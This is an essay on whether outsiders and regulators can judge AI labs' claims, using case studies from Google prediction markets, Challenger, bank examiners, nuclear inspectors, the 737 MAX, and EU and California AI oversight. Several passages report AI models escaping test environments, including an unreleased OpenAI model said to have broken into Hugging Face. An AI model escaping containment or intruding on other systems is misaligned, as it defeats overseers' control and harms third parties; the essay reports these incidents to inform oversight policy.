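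The bets were too optimistic about Google. On questions with two answers, the outcome that was better for the company traded at 46% on average but happened only about 20% of the time. The bias averaged about 10 percentage points across all the questions that had a better and a worse outcome for Google. It came mainly from questions about finishing projects on time, where traders overestimated the chance of success by about 24 points. They showed little bias about demand for Google's products and were somewhat too pessimistic about events outside the company.

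Bad luck probably doesn't explain the bias, because Google's share price more than tripled during the period. The mood at the company seems to have played a part. The bias was about four points larger after a day on which the shares rose 2%, even though a one-day rise doesn't make a project more likely to finish on time. This effect soon disappeared.

Newly hired employees were especially optimistic. Most had come straight from university, and may not have known that deadlines at Google were often goals rather than firm commitments. More experienced traders bet against the optimism and made money, while unsuccessful traders tended to drop out. By the end of the period the bias had essentially disappeared. So employees can learn to judge their company well, at least when they get clear results every three months. Someone at a frontier lab who predicts what AI will do in 2030 doesn't get that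 kind of feedback.

The bets most relevant to AI labs are those people made on their own projects. Team members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and were more optimistic than other traders. Cowgill and Zitzewitz say in their introduction that these bets made no systematic profit or loss, but in their results section they say that the bets earned lower returns. Either way, team members didn't profit from knowing their project better than anyone else did. Some may have bet on their own success to impress managers, since Google displayed the prices on its internal home page. Long-serving programmers at headquarters did better. They knew how the company worked but had less reason to defend a particular project.

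This suggests asking a lab's experienced researchers about a project they don't work on. The evidence doesn't show whether they would predict better than outsiders, because only Google employees could trade.

Suspected insider bets on OpenAI's launches look much more successful. Gizmodo reports that 13 accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement, bet a combined $309,486 on the launch date of the company's web browser. If the owners worked at OpenAI, they probably knew a date the company had already set. Google's project teams had to predict whether they would finish something in the coming months, which is closer to forecasting AI progress.

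### Who sits next to whom

The Google data also show that opinions spread mainly between people who sit close together. If a colleague sitting ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12–20% more likely to take the same side. The similarity faded with distance, and people on different floors of a building agreed no more than people in different cities. A five-foot wall between two desks made no difference. People who named each other as professional contacts also tended to bet alike, though this mattered less than sitting close together, and friendship mattered very little.

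Google's American staff moved desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare each person's bets with those of people who sat nearby at the time, three months earlier or three months later. The bets resembled those of current and past neighbours, but not future ones. This suggests that the similarity didn't arise simply because Google seated like-minded people together, since future neighbours should then have bet similarly too.

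Neighbours may have been sharing useful facts or just their mood, but in either case, ten people who sit together provide less independent evidence than ten people spread across the company. The questions were a side interest for most traders, and casual conversation might have less influence on opinions about their main work. A journalist with two dozen sources at AI labs should still try to find out how many of them work on the same team.

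Google had failed for six quarters to fill a senior post when employees bet heavily that it would fail again. An executive joked to the whole company that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The company changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter. But managers don't always welcome this kind of information. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases, at different companies, in which senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it predicted trouble with a project. Google itself avoided market questions about sensitive subjects such as advertising revenue.

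### How the Challenger engineers got used to damage

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape from a joint in one of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied years of records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found a gradual process that she called the normalisation of deviance, whereas people who blame groupthink usually concentrate on the night before the launch.

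The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They studied the damage and concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, so the flights continued. Later flights caused more damage, but the shuttles landed safely, so the engineers came to regard some damage as normal and were alarmed only when it was worse. In Vaughan's account, nobody set out to break the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before.

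The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he couldn't quantify his concern and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Boisjoly's judgement was partly tacit, and he had to defend it to an organisation that expected numbers.

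Vaughan's account gives a reason to doubt lab employees who say that a risk is under control. If staff have seen several models escape a test environment without causing serious harm, the next escape may seem routine to them. An outsider hearing about it for the first time is more likely to ask why the lab considered escape acceptable. It would be a warning sign if a lab raised its danger threshold each time a model reached it, which is easier to spot if the lab publishes the threshold in advance.

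But the people who tried to stop the launch were also insiders, and they worked on the part that failed. An outsider who relied on NASA's official view would have been falsely reassured. So Vaughan's account supports listening to a lab's engineers, especially when they disagree with its managers. It is less relevant to the speed of AI progress, though employees can presumably get used to rapid progress too.

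### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who interviewed nuclear weapons designers, described a different pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of missile guidance. He sketched how people's uncertainty about a technology varies with their distance from making it. The people who build it know about its weaknesses and the assumptions behind its test results, so they are fairly uncertain. People who are committed to it but only use or manage it are the most confident. Opponents, and supporters of a rival technology such as bombers, are also uncertain. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among committed users and managers the "certainty trough".

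While investigating the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The trough would contain an AI company's executives, sales staff and investors, along with its enthusiastic customers. Researchers who have watched training runs go wrong would be less sure. This matches some of what company leaders and researchers have said. Lab leaders have made bold predictions with specific dates, while two of the researchers in Forethought's interviews disagreed about whether an AI-driven burst of progress would speed up or slow down. An outsider who hears mainly from executives may therefore overestimate how certain people at the lab are.

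MacKenzie's curve was a sketch, and it has exceptions. Google's project teams were more optimistic than experienced colleagues one step away. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, argued in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that some were too attached to their models to see faults that other scientists noticed. Anthropic's staff also overrated Mythos Preview at first. And some opponents of AI companies feel certain that the technology will fail.

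People close to a project seem better able to find its flaws, but they won't necessarily take them seriously. The Challenger engineers knew more about the O-ring damage than anyone else, yet they repeatedly approved flights before the shuttle's last one.

### Four causes of a shared belief

If most employees of a lab believe that AI is progressing fast, it may be because they have seen the same evidence. It may also be a selection effect, if people who already believed this were more likely to join and stay. Colleagues may also make it uncomfortable to disagree, and employees with shares in the company have a financial reason to believe in its product. All four explanations could be true at once, but each should have different observable effects.

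| Cause | Observable sign | Why the other causes wouldn't produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Common evidence | Independent outsiders reach the same view once they see the lab's private evidence | They didn't choose to join, don't have to get on with the staff and own no shares |
| Selection | People hold the view before they apply | They haven't yet seen the evidence, met their colleagues or received shares |
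| Social pressure | People's views change when they move to another team, with no new evidence | They still work for the same company and own the same shares |
| Money | People's views change when they sell their shares | They still have the same evidence and colleagues |

An anonymous survey would miss some of the effects of social pressure. The psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's groupthink cases and concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some advisers had gone along in public without being convinced. In four others, advisers had come to believe what the group believed. Anonymity would reveal only the first kind of agreement, because people who have adopted their colleagues' view will give it in private too. Comparing people's views before and after they change teams could reveal both kinds, provided that the new team doesn't have different evidence.

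The Google markets showed some of these signs. Employees' bets came to resemble those of their neighbours, so contact with colleagues had an effect. New hires were more optimistic than long-serving staff, so working at Google can't have been the main source of the optimism. The new hires may have joined because they already admired the company, or they may not have known how often its projects ran late. The share price's effect was so brief that it looks more like a result of mood than of financial interest.

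Nobody has published such data for a frontier lab, but METR's reviews come close to testing whether common evidence explains employees' views, because Anthropic has shown METR some private information. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about its models, but not about how much the models increased employees' output. Common evidence therefore seems to explain employees' views about the models better than it explains their views about their own productivity.

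A single episode usually can't show why employees agree. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. They may have known that the board was making a mistake, felt loyal to Altman or not wanted to be among the few who refused to sign. They also had money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence that they were right.

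### Dissent and departures

Many lab employees have voiced doubts, whereas under simple groupthink we would expect them to keep quiet. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about its direction. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also spoke up, and so did Mills's sources inside the labs, who remained anonymous.

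Money doesn't easily explain this alarm. Employees with shares gain if investors believe that AI is improving quickly, but they could lose a great deal if governments conclude that the models are too dangerous to sell. Calling a product dangerously powerful can also advertise it, so warnings are most convincing when the people giving them lose something by doing so, as Kokotajlo expected to.

However, most of these people disagreed with their employers about safety, not about the pace of progress. Kokotajlo and Anthropic's founders expected AI to become very powerful soon, and so did OpenAI's leaders. Colleagues can argue fiercely about what to do while sharing an assumption that none of them has tested, so dissent about risk is weak evidence that a lab's staff have examined their beliefs about the pace of progress.

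Some people from the labs have also publicly doubted that AI will advance so quickly. Yann LeCun argued for years, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence. He left in late 2025 to start his own company. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left by then, said in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was about ten years away. Both were famous enough to say unpopular things without much risk to their careers. A junior researcher with the same doubts might take another job without voicing them, and nobody counts how many do.

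Departures can also make opinion within a lab more uniform. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers doubt that progress will be fast, and 20 of the doubters leave. The share who believe in fast progress rises from 70% to 88%, although nobody has changed their mind. Agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused may have silenced others, so we can't assume that people who left without criticising the company agreed with it.

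### The same tests for academics and sceptics

Similarly, when a researcher who expects rapid progress leaves a university for a lab, the department becomes more sceptical on average. The fear of ridicule that came up in Field's interviews may keep remaining colleagues who also expect rapid progress quiet. Academics also rely on much the same evidence as each other, because they mostly use the same public models and read the same papers, some of which describe models that are a year out of date.

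Financial incentives also affect people outside the labs. Someone who sells books or newsletters to readers who dislike AI companies would lose income by saying the companies were right. Organisations that warn about AI depend on donors who are worried about it. Many of their staff also know people at the labs socially, so when the two groups agree, we shouldn't treat their views as independent.

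If a sceptic's view depends on evidence, it should change after they see strong private evidence. Narayanan passed part of this test by telling Cotra in advance what kind of evidence would substantially change his mind. Interviewing academics just before they join a lab would reveal selection. To look for a financial motive, we could check whether critics become more open to the labs' claims after they stop earning money from criticism.

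Social pressure should make people sound more sceptical in public than when their pay depends on accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's paid panel is slight evidence that academics may do this, since its academics and industry members gave similar forecasts, though few of the industry members worked at leading labs.

Academics work for many universities, with different leaders and sources of funding, so their errors should be less alike than those of a single lab's staff. Even so, academics underestimated how soon AI would help to solve a Millennium problem, as did every other group on the institute's panel.

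## How far an outsider can learn

An outsider who doesn't want to defer to a lab's employees can try to learn enough to judge their claims. Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, tested on himself how far this can go. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972 and has kept talking to them ever since. He can't do their calculations or help build a detector, but he thought these conversations had given him interactional expertise, the ability to talk and judge as the physicists do.

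### Passing for a physicist

In the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field answered them. Nine more specialists read both sets of answers and tried to say which were by Collins. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven couldn't tell and two took Collins for the physicist. A news report from the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), gives the same figures. Some retellings are wrong, including *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (Orzel, 2006), which says that seven of the nine picked Collins.

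None of the judges identified him, but seven of them didn't guess. Some of those seven may have had a suspicion they didn't share. A test that made everyone choose would have revealed it, but nine judges would still be too few to detect a weak suspicion, because judges guessing by coin toss would get at least seven out of nine right about 9% of the time.

Tests on other groups suggest that conversation can teach people this much. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour. Collins told Scientific American that when colour-blind people answered questions as if they could see colour, people with normal colour vision couldn't pick them out. Blind people were also much better at passing for sighted than sighted people were at passing for blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk all day, but few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people.

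For Collins's second, more elaborate test of himself, a physics professor at Cardiff University set eight questions, such as why a future detector would need to be underground. Nine people answered them, and Collins shuffled the answers before sending them to markers. The markers gave each answer 4 points if the writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if the writer seemed to understand it, 2 if the answer was unconvincing and 1 if the writer seemed not to know the subject. Each person's total could range from 8 to 32.

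| Who answered | Marked by 4 specialists | Marked by 2 informed social scientists | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The informed social scientists knew Collins's work on gravitational waves and on tests of this kind. The "other physicists" were astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists. The best of them had learned about the subject from seminars, committee papers and popular articles. Even so, the group averaged 2.4 points per answer, only a little better than "unconvincing". Having a related degree and working in the same department as the specialists helped much less than years of conversation with them.

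The markers' results matter more to someone who has to decide which expert to believe. Social scientists with no background gave everyone about the same marks, so they couldn't tell who knew the subject. The informed ones put the groups in roughly the right order, although people with the same background wrote poor answers. Recognising expertise may be easier to learn than displaying it, but two markers are very thin evidence for this. Collins also had the answers marked by two physicists from a university that did little work on gravitational waves. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19, while the other marked almost at random.

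### What fluent talk leaves out

Collins had far more practice than a regulator is likely to get. He did 22 interviews with these physicists in the 1970s. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly every conference and workshop they held, and spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists. We can't infer from his score that a regulator could do as well after a year of meetings.

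*Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of a book by Collins and Evans, makes the more basic objection that their imitation game barred mathematical questions, which would have exposed a sociologist immediately. Collins and Evans defended the rule by saying that many physicists don't need mathematics, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought a physicist from another field would referee a paper better than a sociologist who could talk fluently about it, because the physicist would know how to handle instruments and data.

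The second test is some evidence against that last point, since the neighbouring physicists answered worse than Collins. But refereeing a paper would have given them time to study one argument and check the calculations. The test also asked mostly about established physics. Someone could learn what specialists believe without being able to say whether a disputed new result is right, or how fast the field will advance. To test those abilities, Collins and the physicists would have had to make predictions that could be checked later.

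The test had eight questions and only three specialists took it, so the two-point gap between Collins and them could easily be due to chance. Collins also designed the test and was its main subject. I trust the large difference between the specialists and the untrained social scientists, but I consider the ranking in between provisional.

The most useful part of the second test may be the question Collins got wrong. He thought the main reason to put a detector underground was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind, which shifts the density of the air. When he marked the specialists' answers, he thought they were wrong. After many enquiries he found that he was ten years out of date. Physicists had since worked out that the effect of wind was small and tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He had no way of noticing this on his own, because his old belief had once been correct.

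Collins thinks he could have repaired gaps like this with a few emails. He found it much harder to keep track of whom to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming new evidence for gravitational waves. It looked respectable, and twenty years later it still passed the automatic screening of a large online archive. But Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, because specialists no longer trusted Weber. When physicists detected gravitational waves in September 2015, Collins saved 104 of their emails from the first two days. The emails came from 45 people, and he knew about 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

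AI researchers change their minds quickly. An official who learned the subject thoroughly in 2023 and then stopped talking to researchers would have missed reasoning models, and might not know which newcomers to believe.

### What bank examiners find out

Bank examiners go inside the firms they judge, and economists have compared their judgments with what later happened to the banks. In the United States, examiners typically visit a bank every 12 to 18 months. They question managers and look at records that investors never see, such as those showing the quality of individual loans. Then they rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). Only a few senior people at the bank learn the rating, and they aren't allowed to pass it on, so investors can't simply copy it.

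In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) compared examiners' assessments of large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with those of investors and bond rating agencies. Examiners and rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other forecast changes in a bank's condition. But examiners were generally less accurate than either the stock market or the bond market at predicting later performance, except when their assessment came from a recent visit.

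Bank examiners' inside knowledge goes out of date within about six months. *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) tested how well examiners' ratings predicted which of 9,880 banks would fail between April 1988 and March 1990, when 244 did. It compared the ratings with a statistical model that used seven figures from each bank's public accounts, such as its income and overdue loans. The ratings predicted failures better only if they were no more than two quarters old. After that, an outsider using the public figures could usually make a better prediction than the examiner's rating did.

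The public figures are partly the examiners' work, though. Examiners check a bank's accounts and often make it report losses it had left out, so without them the outsiders' data would get worse. Cole and Gunther therefore recommend using the model between examiners' visits, not in place of them.

### Bad news and good news

A rating mixes what an examiner found inside a bank with what anyone could have read in its accounts. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, separated the two in three steps:

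1. They used 3,992 ratings of 1,079 banks to work out how likely each rating was, given the bank's public accounts.
2. They subtracted the expected rating from the actual one. What remained was their estimate of the examiner's private information.
3. They tested whether it predicted changes in the extra interest that investors demanded for lending to the bank's parent company, which rises when investors think the company is riskier.

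The second step is:

private information = actual rating − (1 × P₁ + 2 × P₂ + 3 × P₃ + 4 × P₄ + 5 × P₅)

Here P₁ is the probability of a rating of 1, and so on. Suppose a bank's accounts imply a 60% chance of a 2 and a 40% chance of a 3, so its expected rating is 2.4. If the examiner gives it a 3, the result is +0.6. High ratings are bad, so the examiner has found bad news.

Examiners' bad news predicted what investors would charge up to nine months later, as long as the examination was recent, but their good news had no predictive value. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that managers announce good news promptly and try to delay bad news, so there is little good news left for examiners to discover. The later journal article, *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (2001), confirms that examinations produce valuable information that bond prices don't immediately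 reflect. It adds that investors also consider how regulators are likely to respond to a bank's problems.

The examiners' nine-month lead is close to the longest that AI lab employees are known to have had over the public. But the examiners had theirs over professional investors with money at stake, and they gained it by visiting the bank rather than working there. This is probably the best evidence that an outsider with access can learn important things a firm would rather not publish.

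More recent data show where access helps. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They could predict 70–80% of the variation in ratings from financial and market data and the company's previous ratings. Examiners departed further from the prediction if they went on site or had an office within 50 miles, but only by about 0.03 of a grade, or 12–15% of the usual departure. Going on site made a difference mainly at companies whose shares weren't publicly traded. It had little effect on the rating when a company already had to publish a lot and analysts followed it closely.

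A larger departure isn't necessarily more accurate. Some examiners were consistently harsher than others, whichever bank they rated. Unexpectedly lenient ratings tended to be followed by more bad loans, when there should have been fewer if the examiners had found hidden strengths. The leniency may have been a mistake, or may have encouraged the banks to take risks. Together with the older result about good news, this gives outsiders a rough rule. An inspector who is more worried than the public evidence warrants has probably seen something, while one who is less worried deserves more doubt.

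Regulators' own staff do much of this research because the ratings are secret. Four Federal Reserve System employees wrote the 2026 study. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024), nobody outside the regulators can assess how much examinations contribute to financial stability. Regulators have an interest in finding that supervision works, although Cole and Gunther's unflattering result also came from inside the Federal Reserve.

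### Inspectors who live beside the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and stations inspectors at nuclear plants full time. The practice began with a trial in 1974. A 1977 study compared five options, ranging from visits by inspectors based in regional offices to an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day. It recommended full-time inspectors on site, and the first 20 started in the 1978 financial year.

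By 1980, Congress worried that one resident inspector might not know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant, and that an inspector who saw the plant's staff every day might stop being objective, according to the NRC's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997). The NRC made resident inspectors generalists and sent specialists from its regional offices to help them. To protect their objectivity, it limited how long they could stay at one site. It has since raised the limit three times.

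| Date | Longest stay at one site | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | To save money on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

None of the increases was based on evidence that inspectors stay objective for longer than the NRC had thought. The 1997 paper says experience showed the five-year limit had helped, but gives no measurements. In *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (GAO, 1983), Congress's auditors had already urged the agency to encourage moves instead of requiring them. The latest increase, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), came with orders to recruit from a wider range of backgrounds and to let inspectors work from home for up to three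 years after a posting.

Many inspectors left long before they reached the limit. In November 1997, the average resident inspector had been at their current site for 1.4 years, and the average senior one for 2.1 years. In the financial year ending that September, 39 of roughly 175 inspectors left the programme. Some recruits had to start at a plant before finishing their training. Such an agency may lose more from inspectors who never get to know the plant than from those who become too familiar with it.

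The NRC also has rules about inspectors' daily conduct. Inspectors usually live near the plant, but the NRC (2022) discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. Under the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities are to spend at least 50 hours a year on site at night, at weekends or on holidays, and to avoid a predictable pattern. When the agency raised the limit at these facilities to ten years, it also began requiring inspectors to spend at least one week a year at another site. This is much cheaper than moving a family, and it lets inspectors see which of their own plant's habits are unusual.

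### When supervisors adopt the firm's view

Congress was worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 1971 the economist George Stigler described it as a kind of trade, in which companies can offer politicians votes and money in return for favourable rules. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry. But an honest official with no such hopes can be captured too, by spending so long with a firm's staff that their assumptions seem like common sense.

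The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found signs of this in its own staff after the 2008 financial crisis. It had examiners working inside some of the largest American banks, and they had failed to stop those banks from taking enormous risks. The New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review what had gone wrong. His 2009 report drew on interviews with about two dozen people. Some thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and so had looked for problems and followed them up less forcefully. One reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

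If three weeks is typical, a limit of ten years, or even three years, comes far too late. But that figure is from one person's remark. Beim also described staff who were reluctant to disagree with their superiors, some of whom waited to hear what the boss thought before speaking, a problem that had little to do with the banks. An examiner who kept an independent view of a bank could still have had trouble getting anyone at the New York Fed to act on it.

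The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that knowing about a problem does little good if no one acts on it. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, there is general agreement that the collapse was a clear failure of supervision. In its own review, the Federal Reserve found that examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had been slow to make it fix them. Outsiders could also see the large losses on the bank's bonds in its published accounts. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners across the country had become more lenient before that year's bank failures, so the problem wasn't only that a few people had grown too close to one bank.

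### Letting the company's own staff do the checking

Instead of learning a company's technology itself, a regulator can rely on the people who already know it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets selected employees of manufacturers approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

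In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off a flight-control system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS for rare conditions at high speed. During development, it extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the extension to lower speeds. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about it.

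The FAA therefore lacked private information that someone could have given it in a sentence. Its officials didn't need years of immersion to see that a stronger system deserved another look. But relying on Boeing's staff made the change easier to miss, because the people who knew the design best answered to Boeing's managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Some of them must have had doubts that an independent engineer could have raised more safely.

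The FAA could not easily have replaced them all, because it would have had to hire many more engineers who understood modern airliners, and most people with that experience work for manufacturers. A regulator that refuses all help from the industry may be independent but unable to follow what the industry is doing.

### How much closeness is worth having

Time inside a firm can reduce one kind of error while adding another. An inspector's estimates will scatter around the truth, and they may also lean to one side. Statisticians combine the two like this:

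average squared error = (random error)² + (bias)²

In the example below, which uses invented figures, an inspector estimates the percentage chance that a plant will have a serious fault, and slowly adopts the staff's belief that the plant is safer than it is.

| Time on site | Random error | Bias | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 0 | 400 |
| 2 years | 10 points | 5 points | 125 |
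| 8 years | 8 points | 20 points | 464 |

With these numbers, an inspector is far more accurate after two years on site, but slightly less accurate than a newcomer after eight. The best time to move an inspector depends on how quickly they learn and how quickly they pick up the firm's assumptions. The NRC chose its limits without measuring either. Three weeks at a bank and ten years at a reactor can't both be a good guide to how quickly inspectors pick up those assumptions.

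The average error also understates the damage from a shared blind spot, because a regulator exists partly to catch mistakes the company has missed. An inspector with large random errors will sometimes raise a false alarm, but may also notice something the staff overlooked. One who shares the staff's blind spot will miss the same mistakes, and both sides will take their agreement as confirmation.

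It helps if the person who learns about a firm from the inside isn't the one who makes decisions about it. An inspector can spend years inside a firm and report to colleagues who have never worked there, as long as the inspector has to explain the reasons for their conclusions. Those colleagues may lack the background to judge the explanation, as the untrained markers in Collins's test did, so they also need some immersion, preferably at a different firm. This doubles the number of trained people a regulator needs, and the NRC has struggled to find enough for one set of posts.

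Regulators could also check their own records for capture by comparing each rating with what the public figures predict, as the bank studies do. If inspectors' ratings grow more lenient the longer they stay with a firm, and the firm's later results don't justify the leniency, the inspectors have probably absorbed its assumptions. If their ratings move further from the public prediction in both directions and prove right more often, the inspectors are still learning and should stay.

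## What AI regulators can see now, and what would show them more

The European Commission can formally demand as much access to a frontier lab's models as the lab's own employees have, but it has mostly just asked questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about models that had broken out of test environments, and was still assessing their replies.

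Four public bodies have some regular view into the labs.

| Body | Legal basis | Start | Can it see unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | 2023 | If the company agrees |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary agreements | 2024 | If the company agrees |
| State of California | SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | No, but it gets summaries of some risk assessments |
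| European Commission | AI Act | August 2, 2026 | Disputed |

The British institute cannot fine a company or block a model, and it has no legal right to test one. But it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart before their release, and published the results in late 2024. Much of its strength comes from the people it has hired. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked on governance at OpenAI. They brought tacit knowledge, and testing new models should help keep it current.

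CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The Next Web, it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often submit versions with weakened safeguards so evaluators can see how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. A few American officials have therefore known things about unreleased models that other outsiders didn't, though mainly about dangers to national security. CAISI has had less success with recruitment. After four days, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen as director.

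### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission investigate companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including the American labs. An investigation can go through these steps:

1. The Commission sends a request for information.
2. It may discuss the model with the company before asking for access.
3. If documents aren't enough, it can demand access to the model, and must specify the technical means and a deadline.
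4. Its own staff or independent experts evaluate the model.
5. It can open proceedings that may end in a fine of up to 3% of the company's yearly sales. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

The third step is unusually strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access may include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission may also make a company switch off the logs that record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't work out from their tests what the evaluators suspect. These rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

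So far the Commission has taken only the first step. In late August it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), puts the number of companies at more than 30. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Stanciuc reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January.

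### Whether the Act covers a model nobody can buy

Employees have their clearest advantage over outsiders in what they know about their company's unreleased models, and the Act may not cover those models. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

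In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters reads this as exempting all testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's model was unreleased when it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, so on this reading the Act's duties would not have applied to the test.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, argues that the Act can apply earlier, because a company that lets its staff use a model for real work has arguably put it into service, even if the company never sells the model. The exemption would then end when internal deployment begins. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU, and the labs do most of their work in California. Apollo suggests that the Act might still apply if the company's European staff use the system's output.

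A lab might test a model in March, let its staff work with it in April and sell it in September. On Küsters's reading, the Commission could demand access from September, and on Apollo's, from April. Neither reading clearly covers the testing stage, when the Hugging Face hack happened. The people who told Bloomberg about the planned investigations suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of the new rules.

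If Küsters is right, the Commission could have every power an employee has over models already on sale. It would learn private information from those models' weights, code and training records, but employees would keep most of their head start in learning what new models can do.

### What California hears about internal deployment

California's SB 53 gives officials much less access but clearly covers internal deployment. The governor signed it in September 2025. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

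- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

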